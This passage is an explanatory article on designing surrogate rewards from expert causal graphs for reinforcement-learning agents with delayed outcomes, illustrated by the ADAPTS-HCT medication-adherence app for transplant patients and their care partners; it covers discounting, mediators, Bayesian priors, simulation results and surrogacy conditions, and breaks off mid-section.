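# Surrogate rewards built from causal graphs for delayed effects in reinforcement learning, and how they mislead

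## The problem of delayed effects, and the tools used to address it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It works best when the reward follows soon after the action that earned it. In many practical problems, the outcome that matters arrives days or weeks later, after many other decisions, so the agent learns slowly or not at all. Designers then often train it on a surrogate reward, a substitute computed from things that change sooner. Many designers build this reward from a causal graph, a diagram of what experts believe causes what. The best-documented examples come from digital health, where the agent typically decides when to send a message to someone's phone.

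A teenager who has come home from hospital after a transplant of blood-forming stem cells must take medicine twice a day to keep the donor's immune cells from attacking the body, and a parent often manages the pills. If an app sends the parent an encouraging message one morning, the parent may feel less distressed that day. If so, the two may get on better by the end of the week, and a better relationship may help the patient take the medicine the week after. Xu, Jajal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Dyads to Enhance Medication Adherence*, designed an agent around this chain for the ADAPTS-HCT medication trial. Their true objective is to maximise the number of doses the patient takes over the whole 14-week run.

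### Why doses alone teach so little

Suppose the agent earns one point per dose and must use those points to work out whether messages to the parent help. Between a Monday message and the first dose of the following week, the app makes fourteen decisions about the patient's messages and six more about the parent's. It may also have set the pair a weekly game. Any of these, or something the app never observes, could explain a good week. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list mood, stress and company as sources of noise, and note that digital prompts tend to have small effects even on near-term outcomes.

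Small effects shrink further as they pass along a chain. As an invented and rather generous example, suppose a message lowers the parent's distress by 0.3 standard deviations, a one-deviation fall in distress improves the relationship by 0.3, and a one-deviation improvement in the relationship raises doses by 0.3. The effect of the message on doses is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. An analyst would need about 350 decisions to detect the effect on distress and about 43,000 to detect the effect on doses. These figures come from the usual formula for comparing two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a 5% significance level, and every decision treated as an independent observation. Twenty-five families, the number planned for the pilot, provide 2,450 parent decisions in 14 weeks. An agent can act before it reaches statistical significance, but with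 so little information its choices stay close to guesses. Xu (2024), in *Designing a Multi-agent RL Algorithm for Improving Post-HCT Medication Adherence*, calls learning the parent's messages from adherence alone "extremely difficult".

Working out which earlier actions produced a later outcome is called the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They explain that delay slows an agent down and also misleads it, because most methods use recency as a rule of thumb and so credit the actions nearest the reward, even when a much earlier one was responsible. In the family's case, a reminder sent on the evening of the dose would get credit for the calm that last week's message to the parent had helped create.

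People who train language models now face the same difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes agents that take 10 to more than 100 turns to finish a task and get one reward at the end. A single wrong step at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) finds that a single final reward gives a sparser and noisier signal per step as tasks get longer.

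### Rewards now and rewards later

At each decision time the agent observes a state (what it knows of the situation, such as recent doses and messages), chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards after discounting:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

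The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight future rewards get. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.5, the same reward seven steps away is worth less than 0.01, so an agent that makes one decision a day almost ignores rewards a week away.

A value function gives the expected return from a state, and a Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state. The Bellman equation ties each state's value to the values of the states that may follow:

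$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \right]$$

The value of a situation under the best policy is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. The agent can therefore learn about distant consequences one step at a time, by adjusting its estimate for the current situation towards the reward it receives plus its discounted estimate for the next situation.

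Now let an app make two decisions, morning and evening, about whether to send a patient a message. A message makes the next dose likelier, but it also wears on the patient, a cost that designers call burden. These invented figures give the chance that the patient takes the next dose:

| Patient's state | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Tired of messages | 0.45 | 0.50 |

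The patient starts rested, and a morning message leaves them tired by evening. Nothing follows the evening decision, so sending is best then in either state, with a value of 0.70 if the patient is rested and 0.50 if they are tired. In the morning, sending has a Q-value of 0.70 + γ × 0.50 and waiting has 0.60 + γ × 0.70. With γ = 1, the totals are 1.20 and 1.30 doses, so waiting is better. With γ = 0, the values are 0.70 and 0.60, so the agent sends. The two actions have equal value at γ = 0.5.

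An agent with γ = 0 behaves as a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks the best action for the current situation and ignores its effect on later ones. In this example it sends both times and loses a tenth of a dose a day. Burden of this kind appears in real data. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports that suggestions to be active had less effect the longer a person had been in a six-week study of 37 sedentary adults.

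Even so, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, observe that most deployed digital health systems are contextual bandits aimed at fairly immediate outcomes. This is because a bandit estimates only the next reward, while full reinforcement learning estimates a long sum of noisy ones. Liao and colleagues explain that a discount factor close to 1 often brings high variance and slow learning. Full reinforcement learning may therefore not have settled on a policy by the time a study ends, whereas a bandit may settle quickly, but on a policy that sends too much. In *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier design for the same transplant patients, Li, Salvat Niell and colleagues (2024) chose a bandit for the weekly game because they expected the game's effect on the following week to be small and the noise to be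 large.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), connects variables with one-way arrows, each of which stands for a direct cause. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) defines it as a graph in which no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A DAG can still represent feedback over time because this week's distress and next week's distress are separate variables.

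In the family's case, a message to the parent affects doses indirectly, along the path message → distress → relationship → doses. Distress and relationship quality are mediators, variables that lie on a causal path between the action and the outcome. A message to the patient has a direct arrow to the patient's next dose. Xu and colleagues also draw a path from the parent's message, through the parent's weariness with the app, to a worse relationship. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum over paths. If the path through distress adds 0.027 and the path through weariness subtracts 0.040, messages reduce the number of doses taken even though each one calms the parent, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

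Two variables can be correlated without either one influencing the other. For example, a week of bad side effects may upset the parent and also make the patient skip pills. The parent's distress would then predict missed doses even if calming the parent did nothing to prevent them, because side effects are a common cause of both. Randomly assigning the message avoids this problem when estimating the message's own effects, since the assignment shares no causes with the family's week. The problem remains for the later links because no trial can randomly assign a good relationship.

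A variable blocks a path if, once its value is known, the path carries no further information from one end to the other. Any variable in the middle of a chain does this. If the chain above is the only route, then once we know how well parent and child got on this week, knowing the parent's distress doesn't further help predict next week's doses. A known common cause blocks the path through it in the same way. *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) explains that a path through a collider, where two arrows meet, is instead closed until someone adjusts for the collider, which opens it. For example, suppose a game and a calm parent both improve the relationship, and neither affects the other. Among weeks when the relationship was good, a calm parent will then be more common in weeks without a game than in weeks with one.

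Xu and colleagues rely on the claim that relationship quality at the end of the week blocks every path from the parent's variables to the next week's adherence. They acknowledge that direct paths may exist between any two variables in their graph, and say they left out those they thought too faint to detect in noisy data. But data too noisy to detect a path also can't rule it out, so the claim rests mainly on the experts' judgement.

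### From a graph to a fitted reward

To get a number out of the graph, designers fit a model along its arrows. Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. For the parent's messages, a simplified version is

$$\text{relationship} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{distress} + \beta_2\,\text{burden} + \beta_3\,\text{message} + \text{error}$$

and ordinary fitting picks the weights β that make the squared errors as small as possible. With the weights in hand, the agent no longer has to wait for the end of the week. The day's distress and burden go into the formula, and the predicted relationship comes out as that day's reward.

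Early in a trial there are too few families to pin the weights down. Bayesian linear regression deals with this by starting from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the designers believe about each weight before the trial, and combining it with the data to give a posterior, the updated belief. For a single weight with normally distributed uncertainty, the posterior mean is a weighted average in which each source counts in proportion to its precision (one divided by its variance):

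$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{\text{prior mean}/\text{prior variance} + \text{data estimate}/\text{data variance}}{1/\text{prior variance} + 1/\text{data variance}}$$

Xu and colleagues give the weight on distress a prior mean of −1. Suppose that the prior variance is 1 and that data from the first families give an estimate of −0.2, with a variance of 0.25. The posterior mean is then (−1 − 0.8) / (1 + 4) = −0.36. If later data give the same estimate with a variance of 0.01, the posterior mean moves to about −0.21 and the prior has little effect. In a short trial, the prior affects the reward for much of the run, so its source matters. Liu and colleagues compute theirs from an earlier trial of the same kind of app. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) pools data from past users of HeartSteps, the activity app that Liao and colleagues worked on,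 while Xu and colleagues use round numbers.

More data cannot correct every error in the weights. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, warn that when a regression isolates the effect of one treatment, the weights on its control variables are unlikely to have a causal meaning. A surrogate reward puts weight on such variables. If side effects cause both distress and a bad week at home, the fitted weight on distress will overstate what a calming message can achieve, and data from more families will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

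### The choice designers face

An agent that maximised doses perfectly would do what its designers want, but it may not come close to that within the trial. The team also cannot easily change the algorithm partway through. Trella and colleagues call the design of an algorithm for a preregistered trial a "one-way door", because altering it after the start would put the trial's validity at risk. A surrogate reward gives a faster and less noisy signal but introduces some error, and Xu and colleagues defend their simple linear model by appealing to this trade-off. An error that makes the reward two points too high for every action is harmless because it does not change their ranking, but omitting burden from the reward can make a harmful message look like the best choice. A mismatch that changes which actions look best is called proxy misspecification.

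Designers use four broad approaches to delayed effects. Xu and colleagues reward the agent for predicted progress along the causal path. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes Oralytics, a toothbrushing app whose designers give a bandit a reward with a cost term for the later harm of too many messages. Liu and colleagues work on a problem in which twelve decisions share one weekly outcome. They keep that outcome as the objective and test ways of passing it back to the separate decisions. They also test potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in a function of the state. Organisations with a long record of experiments can learn from it which early measures predicted the long-term result, and build a proxy from those measures. People who favour different approaches disagree about whether the mediators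 carry the whole effect of an action, whether a model fitted to old data stays accurate once an agent chooses actions to raise the model's predictions, and whether anyone can spot a bad surrogate reward before the run is over.

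## Rewarding predicted progress along the causal path

The ADAPTS-HCT app can send the patient an encouraging message twice a day, send the care partner (often a parent) a daily message about coping and self-care, and offer the two of them a word game to play together during the week. Xu and colleagues assign each choice to a separate agent. In 14 weeks with one family, the patient agent makes 196 decisions, the care-partner agent 98, and the relationship agent, which controls the game, only 14.

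Dividing the work leaves each agent with fewer weights to learn. A single agent choosing all three actions would need 40 weights in its Q-function, because each action can interact with each of nine state variables. The separate agents need 10, 10 and 12. They all learn by randomised least-squares value iteration, in which an agent fits a linear Q-function to its past rewards, adds random noise to the fitted weights in proportion to how uncertain they are, and takes the action that looks best under the noisy weights. An agent therefore tries both actions while it has little data, and mostly takes the better one once it has plenty.

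The patient agent's reward is whether the patient takes the next dose, since a message to the patient affects that dose directly. The other two agents influence doses late and indirectly. For each of them, Xu and colleagues use the causal graph to choose what to predict, fit a linear model to predict it, and use the prediction as the agent's reward.

### How experts draw a graph

Designers get a causal graph by asking people who know the field what causes what. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on online consultations in English primary care. The 20 participants included patients, clinicians, researchers and health service commissioners. They began by brainstorming what the consultations might change and what decides who gets one. For the next step, the organisers planned to start from a graph connecting every variable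 to every other and ask the group which arrows it could safely remove.

The researchers chose to work by removing arrows because the assumptions in a causal graph lie in the missing arrows, which rule effects out. An arrow that is present allows for an effect of any size, even a negligible one. The groups spent their time on other questions, so the researchers had to finish the arrows themselves. They also drew a graph from published studies and merged it with the experts' version. Well-informed people can evidently draw rather different graphs of the same problem. The merged graph for one outcome, the use of hospital services, had 15 common causes of the consultations and the outcome. Both sides had named seven of these, the researchers alone six, and the experts alone two: patients' level of English and their digital literacy.

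Xu and colleagues present their graph as the scientific team's understanding of the main causes, and they support parts of it with published research. For instance, they cite a meta-analysis in which young patients from families with more conflict and less cohesion took their medicine less reliably. This correlation fits the graph but doesn't prove that a better relationship leads patients to take more doses.

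### The arrows in ADAPTS-HCT

The graph has eight kinds of variable, which can be paired in 28 ways. Xu and colleagues describe effects for nine of the pairs:

| Cause | Effect | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the patient | Patient's next dose | More likely |
| Game | Patient's burden during the week | Higher |
| Patient's burden | Patient's doses | Fewer |
| Game | Relationship quality at the end of the week | Better |
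| Relationship quality | Doses in the following week | More |
| Message to the care partner | Care partner's distress | Lower |
| Care partner's distress | Relationship quality at the end of the week | Worse |
| Message to the care partner | Care partner's burden | Higher |
| Care partner's burden | Relationship quality at the end of the week | Worse |

The team classifies relationship quality as either good or poor, using questionnaires that both people fill in at the end of the week. The game and the care partner's messages each have one helpful and one harmful route to the doses, so the agents have to learn whether each helps overall, which the graph doesn't show.

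Interviews with families lend some support to these arrows. For *Exploring Strategies for a Digital Tool to Support Medication Adherence*, Raab, Bowen and colleagues (2026), including several of the algorithm's designers, interviewed 15 patients and 13 care partners. One patient said that a mother's reminders sometimes made them want to take the medicine less, which is the kind of friction the relationship arrow represents. The evidence on burden is mixed. Participants wanted a game of five minutes at most, and one care partner with a full-time job suggested making it optional, but families who saw a mock-up did not expect that reminders to play would be a burden.

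Patients said they missed doses mostly for reasons like sleeping in or being at a friend's house without the pills, neither of which is in the graph. Leaving these reasons out does not bias a comparison between sending a message and staying silent, provided the app's choices do not affect them. However, they do make the number of doses a noisier measure of whether a message helped.

Some of the missing arrows are more questionable. The graph has no arrow directly from the care partner's distress to the doses, and Xu and colleagues expect any such path to be too weak to detect. Yet they report that up to 73% of family care partners carry the main responsibility for managing a young cancer patient's medicine, and a parent in that position might forget a dose on a terrible day. The graph also has no direct arrow from the game to the doses, but this omission is better justified because the designers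 put nothing into the game that rewards taking medicine.

### The game: two weeks of predicted doses

A game offered on Monday adds to the patient's burden during the week, which reduces the number of doses taken that week. It may also leave the pair on better terms by Sunday, which increases the number taken the week after. An agent rewarded only for the current week's doses would be penalized for the reduction but get no credit for the later increase.

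Xu and colleagues start with a linear model of how many doses a patient takes in a week, given what the app knows on Monday morning:

$$\hat{D}(Y, B, A) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 A + \beta_4 A Y$$

Here Y is 1 if the relationship was good at the end of the previous week and 0 if it was poor, B is the patient's burden, and A is 1 if the app offers a game. The last term lets the cost of a game depend on how well the two are getting on. (The formulas and prior weights given here come from the paper's appendix. The main text has a slightly different model with one more input, whether the patient took the last dose of the previous week.)

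The agent's reward for week w applies this model twice:

$$r_w = \hat{D}(Y_{w-1}, B_w, A_w) + \max_{a \in \{0,1\}} \hat{D}(Y_w, B_{w+1}, a)$$

The first term is the predicted number of doses this week, which includes the reduction caused by the game. The second is the predicted number for the following week, which the app calculates once it has the new relationship rating and the next Monday's burden. That number also depends on whether the app offers another game, so the formula uses the higher of the two predictions, on the assumption that the app will make that choice.

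By the end of the week the app has a count of the doses the patient took, but it still uses the prediction for that week. The real count also reflects late mornings and evenings out, while the prediction leaves out variation that the model's inputs do not explain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient with a poor relationship and no burden would take 8 of the week's 14 doses. A good relationship adds 1.5 doses a week, each unit of burden subtracts 0.5, and playing the game subtracts 0.4 that week, or 0.2 if the relationship is already good. This family starts the week with a poor relationship and one unit of burden, and playing the game would leave them with 1.2 units of burden next Monday.

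| | Game | No game |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted doses this week | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Chance of a good relationship by the end of the week | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Predicted doses next week if the relationship is good | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Predicted doses next week if it is poor | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Expected total over two weeks | 15.7 | 15.6 |

The game is barely worth offering. If it raised the chance of a good relationship only to 0.7, the total would fall to 15.55 and the agent should not offer it. An agent that considered only this week's doses would never offer the game, and one that considered only the relationship would offer it in both cases. In the 2024 version of the design, Xu used next week's relationship quality as the game's reward. An earlier draft of the later paper, *Reinforcement Learning on AYA Dyads to Enhance Medication Adherence*, by Xu, Jajal and colleagues, explains that an agent that pursues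 relationship quality may offer the game every week even when that is not best for the doses.

The relationship agent has a discount factor of 0, so it picks whatever gives the highest two-week total. The draft describes this as a two-step greedy policy and a good enough approximation to the total over the whole run. The policy probably undervalues games somewhat. If half of any improvement in the relationship lasted from each week to the next, the reward would count only half of the extra doses that the improvement eventually brought. The same cut-off affects the second term, which includes the burden of a game in the following week but none of its later benefit. With the weights in this example, the better choice for that week is always to have no game.

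### Messages to the care partner: predicted relationship quality

The care-partner agent's reward depends on the claim that relationship quality blocks every path from the care partner to later doses. Suppose that the claim is true, and that a patient takes on average D₁ doses in the week after a good rating and D₀ in the week after a poor one, other things being equal. The expected number of doses next week is then

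$$D_0 + (D_1 - D_0) \times P(\text{good rating})$$

As long as D₁ is larger than D₀, anything that makes a good rating more likely also raises the expected number of doses. The agent can therefore ignore the doses and work towards a good rating, without estimating how many doses a good relationship adds. This is probably the method's most attractive feature, because the link between the relationship and the doses is weak and noisy, and the agent doesn't have to learn it.

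Waiting for the rating would still leave the agent with one piece of feedback for seven messages, so Xu and colleagues pay it a daily prediction of the rating instead. The full formula is:

$$r_{w,d} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{distress}_{w,d} + \beta_2\,\text{burden}_{w,d+1} + \beta_3\,\text{relationship}_{w-1} + \beta_4\,\text{message}_{w,d}$$

Burden is the reading for the following day, after the message has had its effect, and the relationship term is last week's rating.

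The more obvious design, rewarding each agent for its mediator's direct effect on the doses, would fail here. Xu points out that the care-partner agent's reward would always be zero, because distress has no direct arrow to the doses in this graph. The agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another, even though its messages matter later. The 2024 design rewarded this agent for lower distress the next day, and Xu proved that such a reward leads to the right policy in a simplified linear version of the problem. The later formula includes burden, so a message that calms the care partner but also wears them out can lower the reward.

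### The reward before any data

The designers have to give every weight a starting value. These are the prior means:

| Weight on | Relationship agent (predicts doses) | Care-partner agent (predicts relationship) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Last week's relationship | 1 | 1 |
| Burden | −1 (patient's) | −1 (care partner's) |
| Distress | not used | −1 |
| Game or message | −1 | −0.5 |
| Game × last week's relationship | 0.5 | not used |

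Suppose a care partner has a distress score of 1.0 and a burden of 0.4, after a week that ended with a good rating. If the app sends nothing, the reward is 1 − 1.0 − 0.4 + 1 = 0.6. If it sends a message that lowers distress to 0.7 and leaves burden unchanged, the reward is 1 − 0.7 − 0.4 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is worse than sending nothing. If the message lowers distress to 0.4, the reward is 0.7, which is better than sending nothing. The constant and last week's relationship rating cancel out of the comparison. Before any data come in, a message therefore raises that day's reward only if it lowers distress by more than 0.5 with burden held fixed. If it also adds 0.2 to the next day's burden, it has to lower distress by more than 0.7.

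The required fall of 0.5 is quite demanding. If distress is measured in standard deviations, this is a medium-sized effect by the usual convention in behavioural science, and digital prompts tend to have small effects. The required fall is slightly smaller when relief lasts, because this agent's discount factor of 0.5 gives some weight to later days. If half of the relief carried over from each day to the next, a fall of about 0.38 would be enough, again with burden fixed.

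The weight of −0.5 on the message itself is harder to justify from the graph. In the graph, a message affects the relationship only through distress and burden, and the formula already includes both. If the graph is right, this weight should move towards zero as data come in. Until then, it acts as a small penalty on every message sent.

The relationship agent's prior is weighted even more heavily against games. A game lowers this week's predicted doses by one if the relationship is poor and by half a dose if it is good, while a good rating on Sunday raises next week's by one. When the relationship is poor, a game could therefore make up for the lost dose only if it raised the probability of a good rating from zero to one, even ignoring any burden left over on the next Monday.

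How much this matters depends on how quickly the data outweigh the prior. In a footnote to their draft, Xu and colleagues explain that the prior means are guesses at the signs of the effects, and that the prior dominates until about the fifth family. So for roughly the first fifth of the pilot, the two agents would be working for a reward set largely by these round-number guesses. Designers with data from an earlier trial can do better by fitting the starting weights. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* also replaces the reward with its prediction from mediators. Its fitted starting weights, which hardly anyone would have guessed, are 0.029 on the near-term outcome of a message, 0.012 on engagement, and 0.861 on an estimate carried over from the previous decision. However, Xu and colleagues chose a linear model partly because domain scientists can discuss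 its weights, and a clinician who thinks −0.5 is too harsh can say so before the trial starts.

### What the simulations found

Xu and colleagues tested the design in a simulator built from the records of 171 transplant patients and their care partners. They set the effects of messages and games by hand. Each run took 25 simulated families, one after another, through 14 weeks. They did 1,000 runs at each of three standardised treatment effects (STE), 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. The STE here is the gain in total doses under the best policy compared with never intervening, divided by the spread between families who get no intervention.

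Xu and colleagues compared three algorithms: a single agent that made all the decisions, three agents that all learned from doses, and three agents, two of which learned from surrogate rewards. The version with surrogate rewards resulted in the most doses taken at every effect size. The single agent learned more slowly than the three separate agents, as one would expect with 40 weights to learn. All three algorithms learned slowly when the STE was 0.15. Overall, Xu and colleagues report about 3% better adherence than with random delivery, in which the app decides each message and game by coin toss.

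Each family has 196 doses to take over the 14 weeks. If the 3% means percentage points, the gain is about six extra doses per family. If it means 3% more than the patient would otherwise have taken, and that patient would have taken 60% of doses, the gain is between three and four. Only part of this gain is due to the surrogate reward, since the three agents that learned from doses also did better than random delivery. In a separate simulation modelled on the same trial, *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) reports that a fixed random schedule did worse than every learning algorithm tested, so the benefit of learning over random delivery does not depend on one team's code.

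The two three-agent versions differ only in the rewards of two agents, but the version that learned from doses had a serious disadvantage. Its relationship agent also had a discount factor of 0, and its reward was the current week's adherence, so it could learn from the burden of a game but not from the benefit, which comes a week later. Its care-partner agent, with a discount factor of 0.5 a day, gave almost no weight to doses a week away. Some of the surrogate rewards' advantage must come from looking further ahead and some from having less noise, and the experiment can't separate the two. A fairer comparison would use a relationship agent rewarded with the actual number of doses over two weeks.

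Xu and colleagues also tested a case in which the mediators have no effect on the doses. They removed the effect of the care partner's distress on the relationship and the effect of the relationship on the doses, then reran all three algorithms. The surrogate rewards now neither helped nor hurt, since the two three-agent versions performed the same. This is reassuring about the relationship agent. Its prior included a benefit from good relationships that no longer existed, while games still added to the patient's burden, so the patient could have taken fewer doses if the agent had been slow to correct that prior. The test was easy for the care-partner agent because, with those links gone, its actions had no route to the doses in the graph, and a bad reward could not have reduced them.

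Xu and colleagues also tested whether the agents take account of one another's burden. They first searched for the fixed rate of games that gave the best adherence. When the patient agent sent messages a quarter of the time, the best rate was a game every week, and when it sent them three quarters of the time, the best rate was no games at all. They then trained the relationship agent on 1,000 simulated families, 40 times as many as the pilot will have. It offered games in 57% of weeks in the first case and 42% in the second, a small shift in the right direction. These averages include the weeks when the agent was still exploring, and an agent that chooses week by week may not need rates as extreme as the best fixed ones.

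The care-partner agent's learned rate came much closer to its best fixed rate. When the share of weeks with games rose from a quarter to three quarters, the best fixed rate fell from 0.6 to 0.5 and the learned rate fell from 0.61 to 0.45.

### Why the designers accept some bias

Xu and colleagues know that their rewards are inexact. The relationship agent's reward stops after two weeks, a straight line is a crude model for a rating that can only be good or poor, and the graph leaves out arrows that probably exist. They accept this because they think faster learning and less noise outweigh the lost accuracy. The relationship agent will make only 350 decisions in the pilot, which leaves very little time for an accurate but noisy reward to become the better choice.

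*Mediator-Based Reward Design in Online Contextual Bandit* gives this judgement some theoretical support. It considers surrogate rewards that designers build from expert graphs, as in ADAPTS-HCT. If the mediators carry every path from the action to the outcome, the surrogate reward is unbiased and less noisy than the original. If some of the effect bypasses the mediators, the surrogate can still improve learning, provided the run is short enough given the size of the resulting error. The result concerns contextual bandits, so it applies better to the relationship agent, whose discount factor is 0, than to the care-partner agent, which accounts for future rewards.

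This also means the argument depends on the trial being small. Noise averages out as more families take part, but an error in the reward stays the same size. A hospital network that ran the same app with 10,000 families would gain much less from the surrogate reward, and any arrow the experts had missed would still cause just as much error in it.

The trial does not seem to have reported results yet. *An App to Improve Medication Adherence*, a project page from the University of Michigan's d3center, describes an intervention in development with a pilot grant. Raab and colleagues still called the pilot study upcoming in 2026, as did Liu and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Xu, in October of that year. So far, this reward has improved adherence only in simulated families.

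## Why a predicted reward can be easier to learn from

An agent can learn faster from a prediction of an outcome than from the outcome itself, even though the prediction contains less information, because most of what it leaves out is noise. This argument depends on an assumption about how actions affect the outcome, which statisticians first worked out for clinical trials.

### The surrogacy assumption

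Researchers testing a heart drug may wait years for enough heart attacks to compare the groups. They could finish much sooner by measuring the thickness of an artery wall instead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when such a surrogate can stand in for the real endpoint, here heart attacks. *Informed decision‐making* explains that Prentice wanted a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the real endpoint.

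*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, which applies the idea to artery walls and statins, lists four conditions. The treatment must affect the real endpoint, it must affect the surrogate, and the endpoint must depend on the surrogate. The hard condition is the fourth: for anyone who knows the surrogate, the treatment must add no further information about the endpoint. Prentice wrote this in terms of the hazard rate λ, the rate at which people who have so far escaped an event go on to have it. With M for the surrogate and A for the treatment,

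$$\lambda(t \mid M(t), A) = \lambda(t \mid M(t))$$

A surrogate can meet the conditions for one treatment and fail them for another.

In reinforcement learning, A is the agent's action, M is the mediator (or several of them), R is the reward and s is the state. The surrogacy assumption is that, given the mediator and the state, the action tells us nothing more about the reward. For comparing average rewards, a slightly weaker version is enough:

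$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid M, s, A] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid M, s]$$

*Impatient Bandits* (2023), which uses a bandit to recommend content for its long-term results, applies the condition to the predicted reward itself. Given that reward, the long-term outcome must not depend on which action the agent chose. The paper advises designers to test this on data.

The assumption can fail if the action affects the reward without going through the mediator, or if the mediator and the reward share an unmeasured cause. Side effects, for example, can both upset the parent and lead to missed doses. Among days when parents end up equally distressed, those with a message probably had worse side effects, since the message had lowered the distress to that level. Messages would then be associated with missed doses even if all they did was calm the parent.

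Medical statisticians are wary of Prentice's condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for planning trials, considers the criteria important in concept but of limited practical use. Reward designers can use a weaker condition, because they only need the best action under the true reward to also be the best under the surrogate.

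### What the prediction removes

Write g(M) for the expected reward given the mediator, and leave the state out to keep the formulas short. If surrogacy holds, the average of g(M) under any action a is the average of the real reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(M) \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid M, a] \,\big|\, a\big] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

The first step uses surrogacy, which lets us condition the inner average on the action without changing the average's value. The second uses the rule that the overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The best action is therefore the same whether an agent is trained on g(M) or R.

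The law of total variance splits the variance of the real reward into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a) = \mathrm{Var}(g(M) \mid a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid M, a) \,\big|\, a\big]$$

The part containing g(M) is the variance of the prediction. The other part is the noise in the reward that the mediator does not explain, and training an agent on the prediction removes this noise from its reward signal.

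Suppose a message raises M by 0.2, and M also varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is R = 0.3M plus noise, again with a standard deviation of 1. The message raises both R and the prediction 0.3M by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on average. For a given action, the variance of R is 0.3² × 1 + 1 = 1.09, while the variance of the prediction is only 0.09. An analyst who knows the 0.3 therefore needs about one-twelfth as many observations to detect the effect from the prediction as from R.

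Usually nobody knows the 0.3 and the analyst has to estimate it from the same data. *A cautionary note on the power of the test* gives the standard approximation for the variance of a product of two estimates. If a is the effect of the message on M and b is the weight of M in the reward,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a \hat b) \approx b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) + a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)$$

If a message is sent at half of n decisions, the estimate of a has variance 4/n and the estimate of b has variance 1/n. The weighted sum of these variances is 0.09 × 4/n + 0.04 × 1/n = 0.40/n. Directly comparing rewards with and without a message gives a variance of 4.36/n, about 11 times as much. The table uses the same sample-size formula as before, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

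| What the analyst compares | Variance of the estimated effect | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Real rewards | 4.36/n | about 9,500 |
| Predicted rewards, weight known | 0.36/n | about 785 |
| Predicted rewards, weight estimated | 0.40/n | about 870 |

Estimating the weight b adds little error here because any error in b is multiplied by the message's small effect on M. Data from every decision also help to estimate b, whether or not the app sent a message.

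With only one mediator, the agent could learn from M without the weight, just as the care-partner agent in ADAPTS-HCT doesn't need an estimate of how many doses a good relationship adds. Detecting a rise of 0.2 in M takes the same 785 decisions. The size of the weight matters when a message also affects something else, such as burden, and the agent has to trade off the two effects.

Using the predicted reward reduces the number of observations needed by a factor of one divided by the share of the reward's variance that the mediator explains. Here M explains about 8%, which gives the factor of 12. A mediator that explained half of the variance would only halve the number of observations. So the method can save the most observations when the mediator predicts the outcome poorly, which is also when relying on surrogacy is risky. If 92% of the variation in doses has other causes, an action has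 many ways to affect doses without going through the mediator.

A predicted reward can be less noisy than the real one, which is a separate benefit from arriving sooner. *Continuous Attribution of Episodical Outcomes for More Efficient and Targeted Online Measurement* (2022) deals with online product experiments whose outcomes arrive late, but mostly before the experiment ends. The method still replaces the outcome with a regression prediction because the prediction is less noisy. It then credits each interaction with the change in the predicted outcome that followed it.

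The variance falls proportionally less when an agent plans ahead, because predicting the current reward doesn't reduce uncertainty about the patient's next state. In the 2024 talk on the transplant app, Xu analyses a problem in which the mediators are linear in features of the state and action, and the reward is linear in the mediators. Replacing the reward with its prediction then leaves the Q-function unchanged. For an agent that plans ahead, the relevant variance is that of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and it falls by exactly the variance of the unexplained noise in the reward. Suppose that in the example above the value of the next state adds a variance of 1, independent of the reward. The total then falls from 2.09 to 1.09, a reduction of about half instead of eleven twelfths.

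### Where the saving comes from

Suppose the designers doubt the surrogacy assumption and decide to let the data settle it. They fit the reward to the mediator and the message together, so that the message can have a direct effect of its own:

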